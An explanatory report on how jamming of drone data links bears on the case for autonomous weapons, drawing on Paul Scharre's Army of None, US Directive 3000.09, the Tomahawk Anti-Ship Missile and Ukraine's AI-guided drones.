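# Paul Scharre and other defence analysts on lost communications as a reason for autonomous weapons

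## How jamming cuts a weapon off from human supervision

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. Most armed drones instead rely on an operator, sometimes on another continent, who steers the drone over a radio or satellite link, watches the video it sends back and decides what to attack. An enemy can break that link by jamming, which means drowning out a radio or satellite-navigation signal with interference so that the receiver cannot use it. Armed forces that expect jamming therefore have to decide in advance how much a drone or missile may do once it loses contact.

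In *Army of None* (2018), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre names jamming as one of the pressures that could lead militaries to build weapons that choose their own targets. He also names computers' ability to react faster than people and the fear that rivals will build such weapons anyway, but he does not rank the three pressures.

Scharre served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger, then moved to the Pentagon, where he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists him as executive vice president on its page *Paul Scharre*. CNAS also published his report on the safety of these weapons, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The think tank takes no institutional positions, so the report's conclusions are his own.

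Two research institutes have studied many of the same issues. Vincent Boulanin directs the programme on the governance of artificial intelligence at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), according to SIPRI's profile, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) writes technical guides for diplomats, including Grand-Clément's (2023) survey of drones and their land and sea counterparts, *Uncrewed Aerial, Ground, and Maritime Systems*.

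### What the link carries and how jamming blocks it

A drone's data link runs in two directions. According to a Kansas State University textbook chapter, *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, the uplink carries the operator's commands for flying the aircraft and using its payload, which on an armed drone includes the weapon. The downlink returns sensor pictures, payload status and flight data. Signals passing both ways also give the aircraft's distance and bearing, which helps with navigation and aiming.

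Supervising a drone requires both a downlink and an uplink. The operator needs the downlink to see that the drone is heading for the wrong vehicle and the uplink to do anything about it.

A radio receiver has to pick one signal out of background noise. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer distinguish the signal. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it travels. If both transmit at the same power through similar antennas, noise from an enemy jammer one kilometre from a drone arrives a hundred times stronger than commands from an operator ten kilometres away.

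Jamming cuts the aircraft's connection but leaves its engine, sensors and warhead working. A crewed aircraft can lose its radio too, but its pilot can take manual control, which is why, according to Grand-Clément, uncrewed vehicles suffer more from jamming. The Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point says that jamming the small, remotely piloted drones now common in Ukraine usually means attacking the control link.

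Satellite navigation can also be jammed. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the signals of satellites about 20,000 kilometres up, which are so faint when they reach the ground that a modest jammer can swamp them. An enemy who can jam both the control link and GPS can block the operator's commands and, at the same time, prevent the drone from determining its position.

The loss of GPS is easier to engineer around than the loss of communications. Scharre lists guidance methods that need no satellite signal. Inertial systems track a missile's movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers, many cruise missiles compare the ground below with a stored map, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles take sightings on the stars. In his War on the Rocks article *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, Scharre adds that aircraft without GPS can receive position and timing data from one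 another if their data link survives. The operator's judgement about a target has no comparable substitute and can reach the weapon only over the link.

### Degraded and denied communications

The term "lost communications" is used loosely for two conditions with different consequences. Degraded communications still work but are slow, short-ranged or intermittent, while denied communications leave no usable link between the weapon and any human. American planners use one phrase for both, "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited" conditions. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists jamming, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons as possible causes.

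Communications links may often be degraded in a war between capable opponents. Advanced militaries have radios that resist jamming, but Scharre notes that these have a short range and carry little data. Stealth aircraft also have reason to keep their transmissions faint, because a detectable signal gives away their position. A low-bandwidth link to a nearby aircraft might survive in such conditions, but streaming high-definition video by satellite to a base in Nevada, as American forces did in Iraq and Afghanistan, would not be possible.

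The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a project called CODE to let groups of drones work together under jamming. It told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the human commander, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. Scharre estimates that a still picture of 10 to 20 kilobytes is enough for an untrained person to recognise a military vehicle. At eight kilobits to the kilobyte, such a picture would take between 1.6 and 3.2 seconds to send over that link. A 12-kilobyte frame is 96 kilobits and needs about 1.7 seconds over a 56K modem, so the figure in his War on the Rocks article of two such frames every second cannot be right.

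Even at the slower rate of one picture every two or three seconds, a human can approve or refuse a target. That is too slow for flying the aircraft by hand, which is why Atherton (2018), in *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare*, expects low bandwidth to turn pilots into supervisors who send short messages to machines that fly themselves. Scharre acknowledges that pictures this coarse show tanks and missile launchers but are not good enough for finding and tracking individual people.

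Communications can also fail without an enemy. Water hinders radio waves, so an uncrewed submarine can be out of contact for much of its mission even in peacetime. On land, friendly forces crowd the same frequencies. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told Atherton that both congestion and deliberate interference would make battlefield communication difficult.

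### Three kinds of human control, with and without a link

Scharre distinguishes three kinds of control by what the human can do while the machine is working. An imaginary drone can illustrate all three. It patrols a stretch of coast with four missiles, a camera, and software that recognises mobile missile launchers.

When the drone is set up as a **semi-autonomous weapon**, it attacks only targets that a human has chosen. If the software classifies a vehicle as a launcher, the drone sends a picture to its operator and holds fire. The operator sees that the vehicle is a fuel truck and refuses to approve the attack. The human is "in the loop" because the attack cannot go ahead until the human acts.

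As a **supervised autonomous weapon**, the same drone selects and attacks targets itself while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. The operator still receives the picture of the fuel truck, but the drone will fire its missile unless the operator objects in time. Scharre counted at least thirty countries with weapons of this kind in 2018. Almost all of these weapons defend ships, bases and vehicles against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

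The drone is a fully autonomous weapon. It selects and attacks targets when no human can intervene, so the human is "out of the loop". The operator marked out the stretch of coast and launched the drone, and will find out later what it hit.

If an enemy jams the link completely, the semi-autonomous drone cannot send its picture or receive approval to fire, so the jamming in effect disarms it. The fully autonomous drone carries on as before because it never used the link.

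Jamming changes the supervised drone most. The drone is programmed to fire unless its operator intervenes, so when jamming cuts the link, it goes on classifying vehicles and firing at them, and the operator can no longer stop it. By definition it is now a fully autonomous weapon, although its code has not changed. The only thing that can prevent this is its lost-link behaviour, the instructions its designers wrote for when the link to the operator fails, if those instructions make the drone hold fire.

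Scharre illustrates the same change with his robot vacuum cleaner. When he was at home, it ran under his supervision, and he could free it if it got stuck. When he went out, it was fully autonomous on the same setting, and more than once it shut itself in the bathroom and cleaned only that room until he came back.

A supervised weapon is vulnerable to jamming when it operates far from its supervisors. The crew of a ship's missile defence sits beside the system and can, in principle, physically disable it if it stops responding to commands. The operators of a drone two hundred kilometres away can control it only through its communications link.

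A degraded link can have nearly the same effect as a lost one. Scharre considers a weapon fully autonomous if its operator cannot see what it is doing and correct it "in sufficient time". If the coastal drone fired two seconds after classifying a vehicle, but its modem-speed link delivered a picture only every three seconds, the operator's veto would regularly arrive after the missile had left. The drone would be fully autonomous by Scharre's definition, even though it nominally had a supervisor.

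### Freedom to search

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who chose its target. Losing contact does not by itself make it autonomous, since nobody can recall an arrow or a bullet either. Scharre illustrates this with the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon that can fly up to 500 nautical miles. In a simulation published by its maker, Lockheed Martin, a sailor launches missiles at an enemy cruiser located by satellite. On the way, the missiles enter a zone without communications or GPS, where they steer around unforeseen air defences. Near the end, their sensors detect five objects, and the software identifies the one ship that matches the sailor's order. Scharre classes the missile as semi-autonomous because a human chose the ship, even though nobody can contact the missile during the later part of its flight.

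His reading depends heavily on that video. Lockheed's written description originally used the word "autonomous" three times. After a critical *New York Times* article in November 2014, the company changed the word to "semiautonomous" in several places, and later removed both words. Scharre presumes that the missile itself did not change.

Neither contact with humans nor intelligence determines whether a weapon is autonomous. Scharre treats the task a machine performs, its relationship to the human and its intelligence as separate dimensions, any of which can increase without the others. For weapons, he emphasizes freedom, meaning how long and over how wide an area the weapon may search for something to attack.

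The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American anti-tank bomb, shows why a weapon's intelligence is a poor guide to its autonomy. It scatters forty small discs over several acres. Each disc uses laser and infrared sensors to detect a vehicle beneath it, then fires without a human approving the shot. But a disc has only a few seconds to look, so the aircrew must already know that a group of tanks is there. A sea mine is far cruder and can lie in wait for years, but it cannot go looking for a ship. One variety, the encapsulated torpedo mine, is moored to the seabed and releases a homing torpedo. The American version had a published range of 8,000 yards, which brings it much closer to an autonomous weapon than an ordinary mine is.

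Loitering munitions are single-use weapons that circle over an area, look for a target and dive into it. They can have a great deal of freedom in both time and space. Some send pictures to an operator for approval, but the Israeli Harpy does not. It searches for enemy radars, which are easy to detect because they transmit, and is Scharre's standard example of a fully autonomous weapon in service.

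Another DARPA project, Fast Lightweight Autonomy, aimed to fly small quadcopters through a cluttered warehouse at up to 45 miles per hour without a pilot. The aircraft were unarmed, and the project did not involve finding targets. But Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who wants a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, told Scharre that he saw the project as a building block for swarms of small drones that hunt people. Scharre answers that target-finding is a separate technology, though he grants that for some targets it may not be complicated. Russell's worry is about what engineers could add later, and it does not change what a given drone does when its link fails. A drone that can find its own way through a jammed area may still be carrying a warhead to a spot that a human selected.

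Writers on the subject do not share a vocabulary for these differences. Grand-Clément uses "autonomy" for navigation and object recognition, and explicitly excludes the use of weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, complain that people apply the same terms to a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and to a machine that decides on its own whom to kill. After a decade of talks, diplomats in Geneva had only recently agreed on how to characterise such weapons and still had no definition. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, rather than whether it is autonomous. Scharre's measure of freedom in time and space also allows for degrees, though his three kinds of control are sharply divided by what the human can still do.

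## Scharre's argument from lost communications to autonomy

Scharre builds this argument piecemeal over several chapters of *Army of None* and never numbers its steps. In order, they are:

1. Uncrewed weapons depend on communications links with the people who control them.
2. A major military power can jam those links.
3. Some valuable targets move, so nobody can choose them before launch.
4. A weapon that has lost its link must therefore either give up those targets or choose among them itself.

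Militaries can avoid the last step by accepting that they will lose the targets. Scharre therefore writes only that battlefield pressures "could" drive them to take humans out of the loop. The strength of that pressure depends on how often all three premises hold at once.

### What still depends on the link

Scharre argues that when engineers take the crew out of an aircraft, they also remove the best decision-maker available and have to reach it by radio instead. In 2018 most military robots were remotely controlled and could do only simple tasks on their own.

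That dependence has been shrinking task by task. Pilots flew the Predator and Reaper drones from the ground with stick and rudder. Operators of the US Army's Gray Eagle use a keyboard and mouse to tell the aircraft where to go, and it flies itself there. The US Navy's X-47B, an unarmed experimental jet, landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and took on fuel from another plane in 2015, both under software control.

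Software can also keep a group of aircraft working together. At Camp Roberts in California, Scharre watched researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School stage mock dogfights between two teams of ten drones. Each team's human commander only clicked a button to start. The same researchers tried a method in which drones bid for tasks, as in an auction, and it kept working when up to 90 per cent of the communications within the swarm failed.

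Jamming therefore need not bring a drone down or scatter its formation. It still prevents a person from deciding to attack, but an armed drone needs that decision only because its owners want a person to make it. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars without a person approving each target, shows that engineers can leave the person out. So the first premise is partly a fact about policy, and the argument depends on whether militaries will keep that policy once jamming makes it a disadvantage.

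### How much jamming it takes

Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan generally could not jam American drones. Scharre expects that major powers "almost certainly" will be able to disrupt or deny communications, but he describes communication under such conditions as challenging rather than impossible. He limits his argument accordingly, because a human can still approve targets over a degraded link.

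A 12-kilobyte picture of a target takes 1.92 seconds to arrive over the 50-kilobit-per-second link that DARPA assumed for its CODE drones. A much slower link could still work. The same picture takes about 19 seconds at 5 kilobits per second, and a little over a minute and a half at 1 kilobit per second. The operator's reply is a yes or a no, which needs almost no capacity. A wait of that length may not matter if the target is a parked missile launcher, but it matters a good deal if the launcher is about to fire.

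A DARPA video from May 2016 shows how one person might supervise several aircraft this way. The operator commands four groups of two to four aircraft each, draws a box on a map and orders one group to find and destroy the anti-aircraft guns inside it. The operator confirms what each suspected target is and approves firing as a separate step. In one case, the software displays 90 per cent confidence that it has found an SA-12 surface-to-air missile system, along with a photograph and a diagram showing that the expected damage would stop just short of a hospital. The operator clicks "Yes" to approve the strike. If sixteen aircraft shared a single 50-kilobit link and each found a target at the same moment, the last picture would arrive after about 31 seconds.

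This arrangement fails only when communications are denied, and Scharre does not estimate how often a capable enemy could do that over a whole search area. Another DARPA video suggests what might happen if one did. Two teams of aircraft are flying to a target chosen by a human when a "critical pop-up target" appears, and one team diverts to attack it. A human commander is supervising but does not have to approve the new target. The aircraft attacking the pop-up target are supervised autonomous weapons, and they would be fully autonomous if the link were jammed.

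Scharre concludes that CODE seemed to allow this, although DARPA's aim was cooperation between aircraft, not autonomous attack. DARPA asked developers to send the commander enough imagery to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and is vague enough to cover both videos.

### Targets that nobody can choose in advance

A planner can give a missile the coordinates of a fixed target, such as a bridge or a bunker, before launch, so a person has still chosen the target even if the missile's link is later jammed. Although ships move, a crew can pick one out and leave the missile to find it again, as in Lockheed Martin's video of the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. The third premise applies to what DARPA called "mobile or rapidly relocatable targets", such as missile launchers that drive off after firing.

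Two weapons that attack radars differ in how much their users must know about the target's position. The American HARM missile has a range of a little over 90 kilometres and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useful only if the aircrew already has a particular radar to fire at. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometres, so its users need only suspect that there are radars somewhere in the area.

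The number of targets that fall under this premise depends on the rest of the force. If a satellite or patrol aircraft spots a launcher and a missile arrives within minutes, a human has still chosen the target. The longer the gap between the sighting and the attack, the more the weapon has to search.

The argument also assumes that the weapon can recognise its target, which the list above does not include. Tanks, unlike radars, do not transmit, and an American loitering munition meant to hunt them, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, never got beyond development. Scharre wrote in 2018 that target-recognition software had historically been too poor to trust with an attack, though CODE's designers hoped to improve it by combining views from several aircraft. The software has since improved. Russia deployed a loitering munition in February 2025 that can reportedly select and attack targets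 with no operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But letting a weapon choose its target is hardly a workable alternative to giving up the target if its software cannot tell a launcher from a fuel truck.

### What a drone may do when its link fails

Someone has to decide before takeoff what a drone will do if it loses its communications link. Scharre presents this decision as a series of questions covering five possibilities, and engineers were already answering those questions in code when he wrote.

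| Lost-link behaviour | Who chooses the target | Kind of weapon while jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | Nobody; no attack | None in use |
| Observe only | Nobody; no attack | None in use |
| Strike fixed targets approved before launch | A human | Semi-autonomous |
| Defend itself | The software | Fully autonomous |
| Hunt new targets | The software | Fully autonomous |

If the imaginary coastal drone that searches for missile launchers goes home when it loses its link, the enemy has protected every launcher on that coast with just a jammer. If it stays and takes pictures, the operator can see them once the link returns or the drone lands, but the launchers may have moved by then. If it strikes a fixed target, as a cruise missile does, it uses its missiles but leaves the launchers intact. The drone can attack the launchers without a link only if it hunts them itself.

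Self-defence is harder to classify. Scharre asks separately whether a drone may return fire and whether it may fire first. When a drone returns fire, the enemy has already revealed the target by shooting. To fire first, the drone's software would have to judge that an attack is coming, which risks starting a fight that nobody ordered.

Scharre's questions leave out the option of finishing an attack that a human has already ordered. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. This capability, called terminal guidance, lets a semi-autonomous weapon hit a moving target under jamming. It works if the jamming begins close to the target, after the operator has chosen it, but not if the jamming covers the drone's whole search area, because then no human can see the launcher.

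### Lost communications in US Directive 3000.09

Scharre's working group drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on this problem. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to plan for "degraded or lost communications". In that event, the weapon must not select and attack any target that an authorised human had not already selected. A jammed drone could return home, observe, strike approved targets or finish an attack. It could not choose and attack new targets and, on a plain reading, could not fire back at an attacker.

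Under the rule, a service that wanted a drone to hunt for targets while jammed could still apply for a senior review, in which two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before it entered service. If the need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive everything except the legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, writes that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review.

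The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier text, omits the sentence on lost communications, but another rule preserves much of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon now avoids the senior review only if it has no intended autonomous mode, so a drone built to start hunting for targets when jammed would still need senior approval. The new text no longer includes an explicit duty to ensure that a semi-autonomous drone does not begin selecting targets when its link fails. General requirements on testing and limiting failures now have to cover that case, and the Pentagon's list of possible causes of failure includes jamming and degraded communications.

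In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) annotated the new text, commenting only on the changes he considered most significant. Beside the paragraph that used to contain the sentence, he notes that any weapon with an autonomous mode must now be reviewed, but does not mention the deletion. He points out that the Pentagon's testing measures once had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected and now have to "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch objects to the same change.

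Elsewhere the wording became stricter. Under the 2012 rule, a weapon that could not complete an attack within the time its commanders intended should stop or "seek" further input from its operator. Since 2023 it has to stop or "obtain" that input. A jammed weapon can seek input and receive none, so its only option under the newer wording is to stop. The Pentagon also added limits on area to the limits on time, and Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time or area. But these limits do not require a jammed weapon to stop while it is still inside its permitted area and hours.

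The 2023 revision matters most for drones that defend themselves. Supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles no longer need a senior review, provided they attack objects and not people. Scharre notes that under the old rules, a supervised weapon could skip the review only if it was located with people who could shut it down by hand. Now its supervisors may be elsewhere and depend on a network that an enemy can jam. The Pentagon defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene even after a failure, and it counts jamming as a cause of failure. Read strictly, this definition requires the drone to hold fire once it loses contact with its supervisor, but the directive doesn't say so explicitly.

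Michael Horowitz, who directed the responsible Pentagon office at the time, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. That description is fair for weapons designed to search for targets while jammed, since both versions require senior review for them, but it is less convincing for supervised weapons on drones.

President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

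### The missile that officers did not want to fire

One objection to the whole argument is that the US Navy once had a missile that could search for targets with no communications link, and its officers did not much want it. Scharre identifies this missile, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which the Navy fielded from 1982 to 1994, as the first fully autonomous weapon in service. A ship or submarine would launch it over the horizon towards where Soviet ships might be. The missile would then fly a search pattern, looking for their radar signatures, and attack a ship if it found one. The Navy never fired it in combat.

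Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on TASM in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The missile could fly farther than the ship's own sensors could reach, so the crew relied on a helicopter or patrol aircraft to locate the target. Unless that aircraft kept watching, the target's reported position became outdated. After half an hour, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last reported position, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area would be four times as large.

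TASM could search such an area, but it could not reliably tell a Soviet warship from a merchant vessel in the way. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war, but in anything less they were unlikely to get permission to fire. McGrath also worried about wasting missiles. He did not have many, any that found no target would be lost, and, as he put it, "I may have to fight tomorrow".

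When Scharre asked what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a datalink over autonomy. With a link, the crew can send the missile its target's new position. Weapon designers have also favoured datalinks. The newer land-attack Tomahawk has a two-way satellite link, so its operators can look at a target after the first missile hits and divert the later ones if the target is already destroyed. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a link through which an operator can pick the target. In 2018 Scharre knew of only one fully autonomous loitering munition still in use, although the technology was decades old.

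This record is strong evidence that armed forces do not adopt autonomous weapons merely because they can. It is weaker evidence about jamming, because an enemy would attack the datalink McGrath wanted. Scharre himself points out that the more weapons depend on networks, the more an enemy gains by jamming them, and that a missile or drone that loses its network has only its own software to guide it.

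Scharre's answer to the worry about waste is that drones are reusable. A drone can search a wide area, find nothing and fly home with its missiles still on board, so sending one out on weak evidence wastes little. This answers only half of McGrath's complaint. A drone that searches longer and farther than TASM will also come across more merchant ships, and it is safer only if its software is better at recognising them.

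Scharre expects reusability to make autonomous search more attractive, but it also means that less is lost by ordering a drone home. A missile that does not strike its target is lost anyway, while a jammed drone that turns back can fly again the next day.

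## Whether lost communications are the main reason for autonomy

Scharre comes closest to ranking his three pressures in chapter 19 of *Army of None*, where he writes that the chief rationale for fully autonomous weapons seems to be the assumption that others might build them. By his account, then, jamming is not the main reason for leaving humans out of the loop. But fear of rivals cannot be the whole explanation, because a rival's autonomous weapon is a threat only if it can do something a human-controlled weapon cannot, such as react faster or keep operating without a communications link.

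### Which motive explains which weapon

Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen give a longer list of motives in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study for SIPRI. Drawing on Scharre's earlier work, they name speed, agility, accuracy, persistence, reach and the coordination of large numbers of weapons, and add lower staffing costs. They place lost communications under reach, because an autonomous weapon can operate where an enemy blocks radio and GPS. Reach also covers deep water and the Arctic, where communications are poor even without jamming.

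One way to separate these motives is to ask which of them would remain if nobody could jam a radio link.

| Motive | Weapons it explains best | Does it remain if nobody can jam the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Missile defence on ships and bases | Yes |
| Lost communications | Long-range attack on moving targets in defended territory | No |
| Staffing | Large groups of drones under one operator | Yes |
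| Accuracy | Interceptors that have to hit small, fast targets | Yes |
| Fear of rivals | Whatever a rival might build | Yes, but with one less advantage to fear |

Missile defence systems have automatic modes because attacks happen fast, not because of jamming, which hardly affects a crew sitting beside the launcher. For a drone looking for missile launchers two hundred kilometres inside enemy territory, lost communications are a stronger reason for autonomy than speed. A human would usually have time to approve a target, but may have no link to the drone.

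Reducing staff is a stronger motive for autonomy than it sounds. SIPRI cites an estimate that a single drone on continuous watch needs ten pilots, ten sensor operators, ten mission controllers and another eighty people to handle the data. The US Air Force calculated that letting one pilot control several aircraft could cut personnel by half or more. But most of those 110 people handle the data, so much of the saving would have to come from software that sorts the pictures, which does not require a weapon to choose its own target.

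Boulanin and Verbruggen also list reasons why armed forces hold back from adopting autonomy. Pilots and soldiers distrust equipment that might fail at a crucial moment, and some see it as a threat to their profession. In one survey of US Air Force pilots, a third said they would rather leave the service than fly a drone. Engineers have no established way to test how software will behave in unforeseen situations. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. The Israeli Harpy can recognise a radar but cannot detect whether people live next to it. The Pentagon cancelled its tank-hunting Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, reportedly in part because the weapon was meant to be fully autonomous.

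The technical obstacle is most serious for the argument from jamming, because jamming creates the greatest demand for autonomy in the conditions where the software is least dependable. SIPRI judged in 2017 that unsupervised autonomy was safe and reliable only in predictable places without a capable opponent. An enemy who can deny communications is by definition capable, and will probably use decoys too.

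Five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Boulanin and Verbruggen expected armed forces to adopt autonomy slowly. They thought only a drastic change in world security and a major war between modern militaries could speed this up significantly.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence that jamming pushes armed forces towards autonomy of some kind. According to Trench Art, a newsletter by the defence journalist David Axe, Ukrainian developers were working on AI guidance by mid-2023 because they knew they had a jamming problem. The software was meant to take over and finish the attack if a drone lost its command signal. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that the first drones to receive the technology on a large scale, in 2025, were small first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, which a pilot flies by watching the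 drone's video. Fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front, followed in 2026.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who calls himself Mex described attacking what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said that without the extra guidance "we simply could not hit it".

This is terminal guidance, and the drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon because the pilot picked the tank. The Norwegian journalist Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones in Ukraine") that pilots still fly the drones by hand until the last stretch. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable from a military point of view.

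Jamming is not the only reason for installing such software. The Octopus-100 is a drone that Britain and Ukraine agreed to build together to intercept other drones. According to Forces News, it steers itself in the last phase by image recognition, which makes a hit much more likely. This would be useful against a small, fast target even with a perfect link. Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* that Russia then began fitting jammers to some of its Shahed long-range attack drones to disrupt the interceptors. A Ukrainian official played down the change and an American analyst thought the early results mixed, but the jammers are a second reason for making interceptors steer themselves.

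The shortage of pilots is another reason for autonomy. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting, mentions Pasika, a Ukrainian system that lets one operator manage dozens of drones at once.

### What the figures can and cannot show

Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to publish a count of the drones it loses to jamming. The highest figure in circulation is in the headline of EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, which attributes it only to "reports", so it deserves little weight. Ukraine's General Staff estimated that Russia lost 1,835 drones on 14 August 2026, according to UK Defence Journal, but the defence ministry's summary does not separate drones lost to jamming from those shot down.

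Successful attacks are better documented. Ukraine's defence ministry counted nearly 820,000 verified drone strikes in 2025 (Biggs, 2026, *Ukraine says drone campaign logged nearly 820,000 verified strikes in 2025*). Ukraine assembled some 3.5 million drones that year, which would mean fewer than one verified strike for every four drones. That ratio is not a hit rate, because some drones only carry cameras, some drop bombs and return, and others were still in storage at the end of the year. It also doesn't show how many drones failed because of jamming rather than bad weather, bad aim or gunfire.

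The most useful estimate of the effect of guidance software comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that drone strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed with autonomous navigation, because the drones depend less on a stable link and less on the pilot's skill. Part of the improvement comes from replacing a tired or inexperienced pilot, so the figure would overstate the effect of jamming.

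Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable provide a rough test of how much lost communications matter, because they cannot be jammed and their failures must have other causes. Army Technology reports that they fail to hit a target as much as 80 per cent of the time, partly because some find nothing suitable to attack. Even if the true figure is much lower, restoring lost links would not prevent most failures.

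Soldiers are also cautious about how much the software contributes. A Ukrainian operator of the Hornet, a middle-strike drone that destroyed large numbers of Russian supply vehicles in 2026, told NV that he would not credit the improvement to one aircraft. He said crews had gained experience, intelligence units were sharing more, and decisions took less time.

The share of drones with such software is also uncertain, and depends on the definition used. In March, the retired general David Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that drones with AI-assisted targeting numbered in the thousands, among millions of remotely controlled ones. They count any drone that can find and strike a target without continuous control. By early September, a defence source had told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three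 months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026). Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that Ukraine's war uses up about 200,000 remotely controlled drones a month, or 600,000 in three months, so the Hornets would add less than 2 per cent to that total, though they account for a much larger share of the long-range attacks.

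### Has jamming led to weapons that pick their own targets?

An FPV pilot can usually see the target tank before the link fails. A Hornet flies more than 200 kilometres, so its crew may lose contact with it before any truck comes into view. If the drone then attacks a truck, its software must have chosen the target. Scharre's argument concerns this situation, and Ukraine's middle-strike campaign is the first large test of that argument.

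It is unclear what the Hornet does in that situation. Janes describes a system for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", which could mean either kind of software. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI helps middle-strike drones fly without reliable GPS and identify targets in the final phase, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). Identifying a target could mean recognising the one an operator marked or finding a new one. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the drone is said to identify targets by itself, but that AI's exact role is very difficult to establish.

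Russian accounts are no clearer. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads a Russian drone design centre, told state media in July 2026 that the Americans who built the Hornet had left the choice of target entirely to program code, and warned that it might hit a bus full of children (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). In October he said that the Hornet had no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Both statements could be true, since a weapon can choose targets by preset rules, as the Harpy has done with radars for decades. But Kuzyakin has an obvious interest in portraying an enemy weapon as reckless or unimpressive, and neither statement shows how Ukrainian crews use it.

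The clearest claim that a machine selected the people it killed concerns a test near Bakhmut in about 2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made the test public. According to its source, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters flew to a selected area with instructions to destroy everything in it, and at least two Russian soldiers died. Kokhanovskyy thinks Ukraine should relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal therefore introduces the story with "if true" and describes the test as a one-off.

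Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, treats the test as fact and adds a second case, the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. He cites a *Guardian* news briefing for the second case.

An older case comes from Libya, where forces allied with the government in Tripoli used Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions against retreating troops in 2020, according to a United Nations panel of experts that reported the following year. The panel described the weapon as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator, which would make it a direct example of Scharre's argument. But the panel did not establish that the drones were in that mode when they attacked or that they killed anyone. Their manufacturer, STM, denied that they attack without an operator's command. In *Foreign Affairs*, Mark Milley and Eric Schmidt nevertheless call the weapon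 autonomous. Milley was the top US military officer until 2023, and Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded the company that makes the Hornet.

The ability of weapons to choose and strike targets on their own is better established outside combat. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a NATO-backed Swedish drone did so using a map that a human had drawn. There is little documentation of whether armies use such weapons regularly, or whether they do so because of jamming. Even if every detail of the Bakhmut story is right, it includes no evidence that humans were left out because of a lost link.

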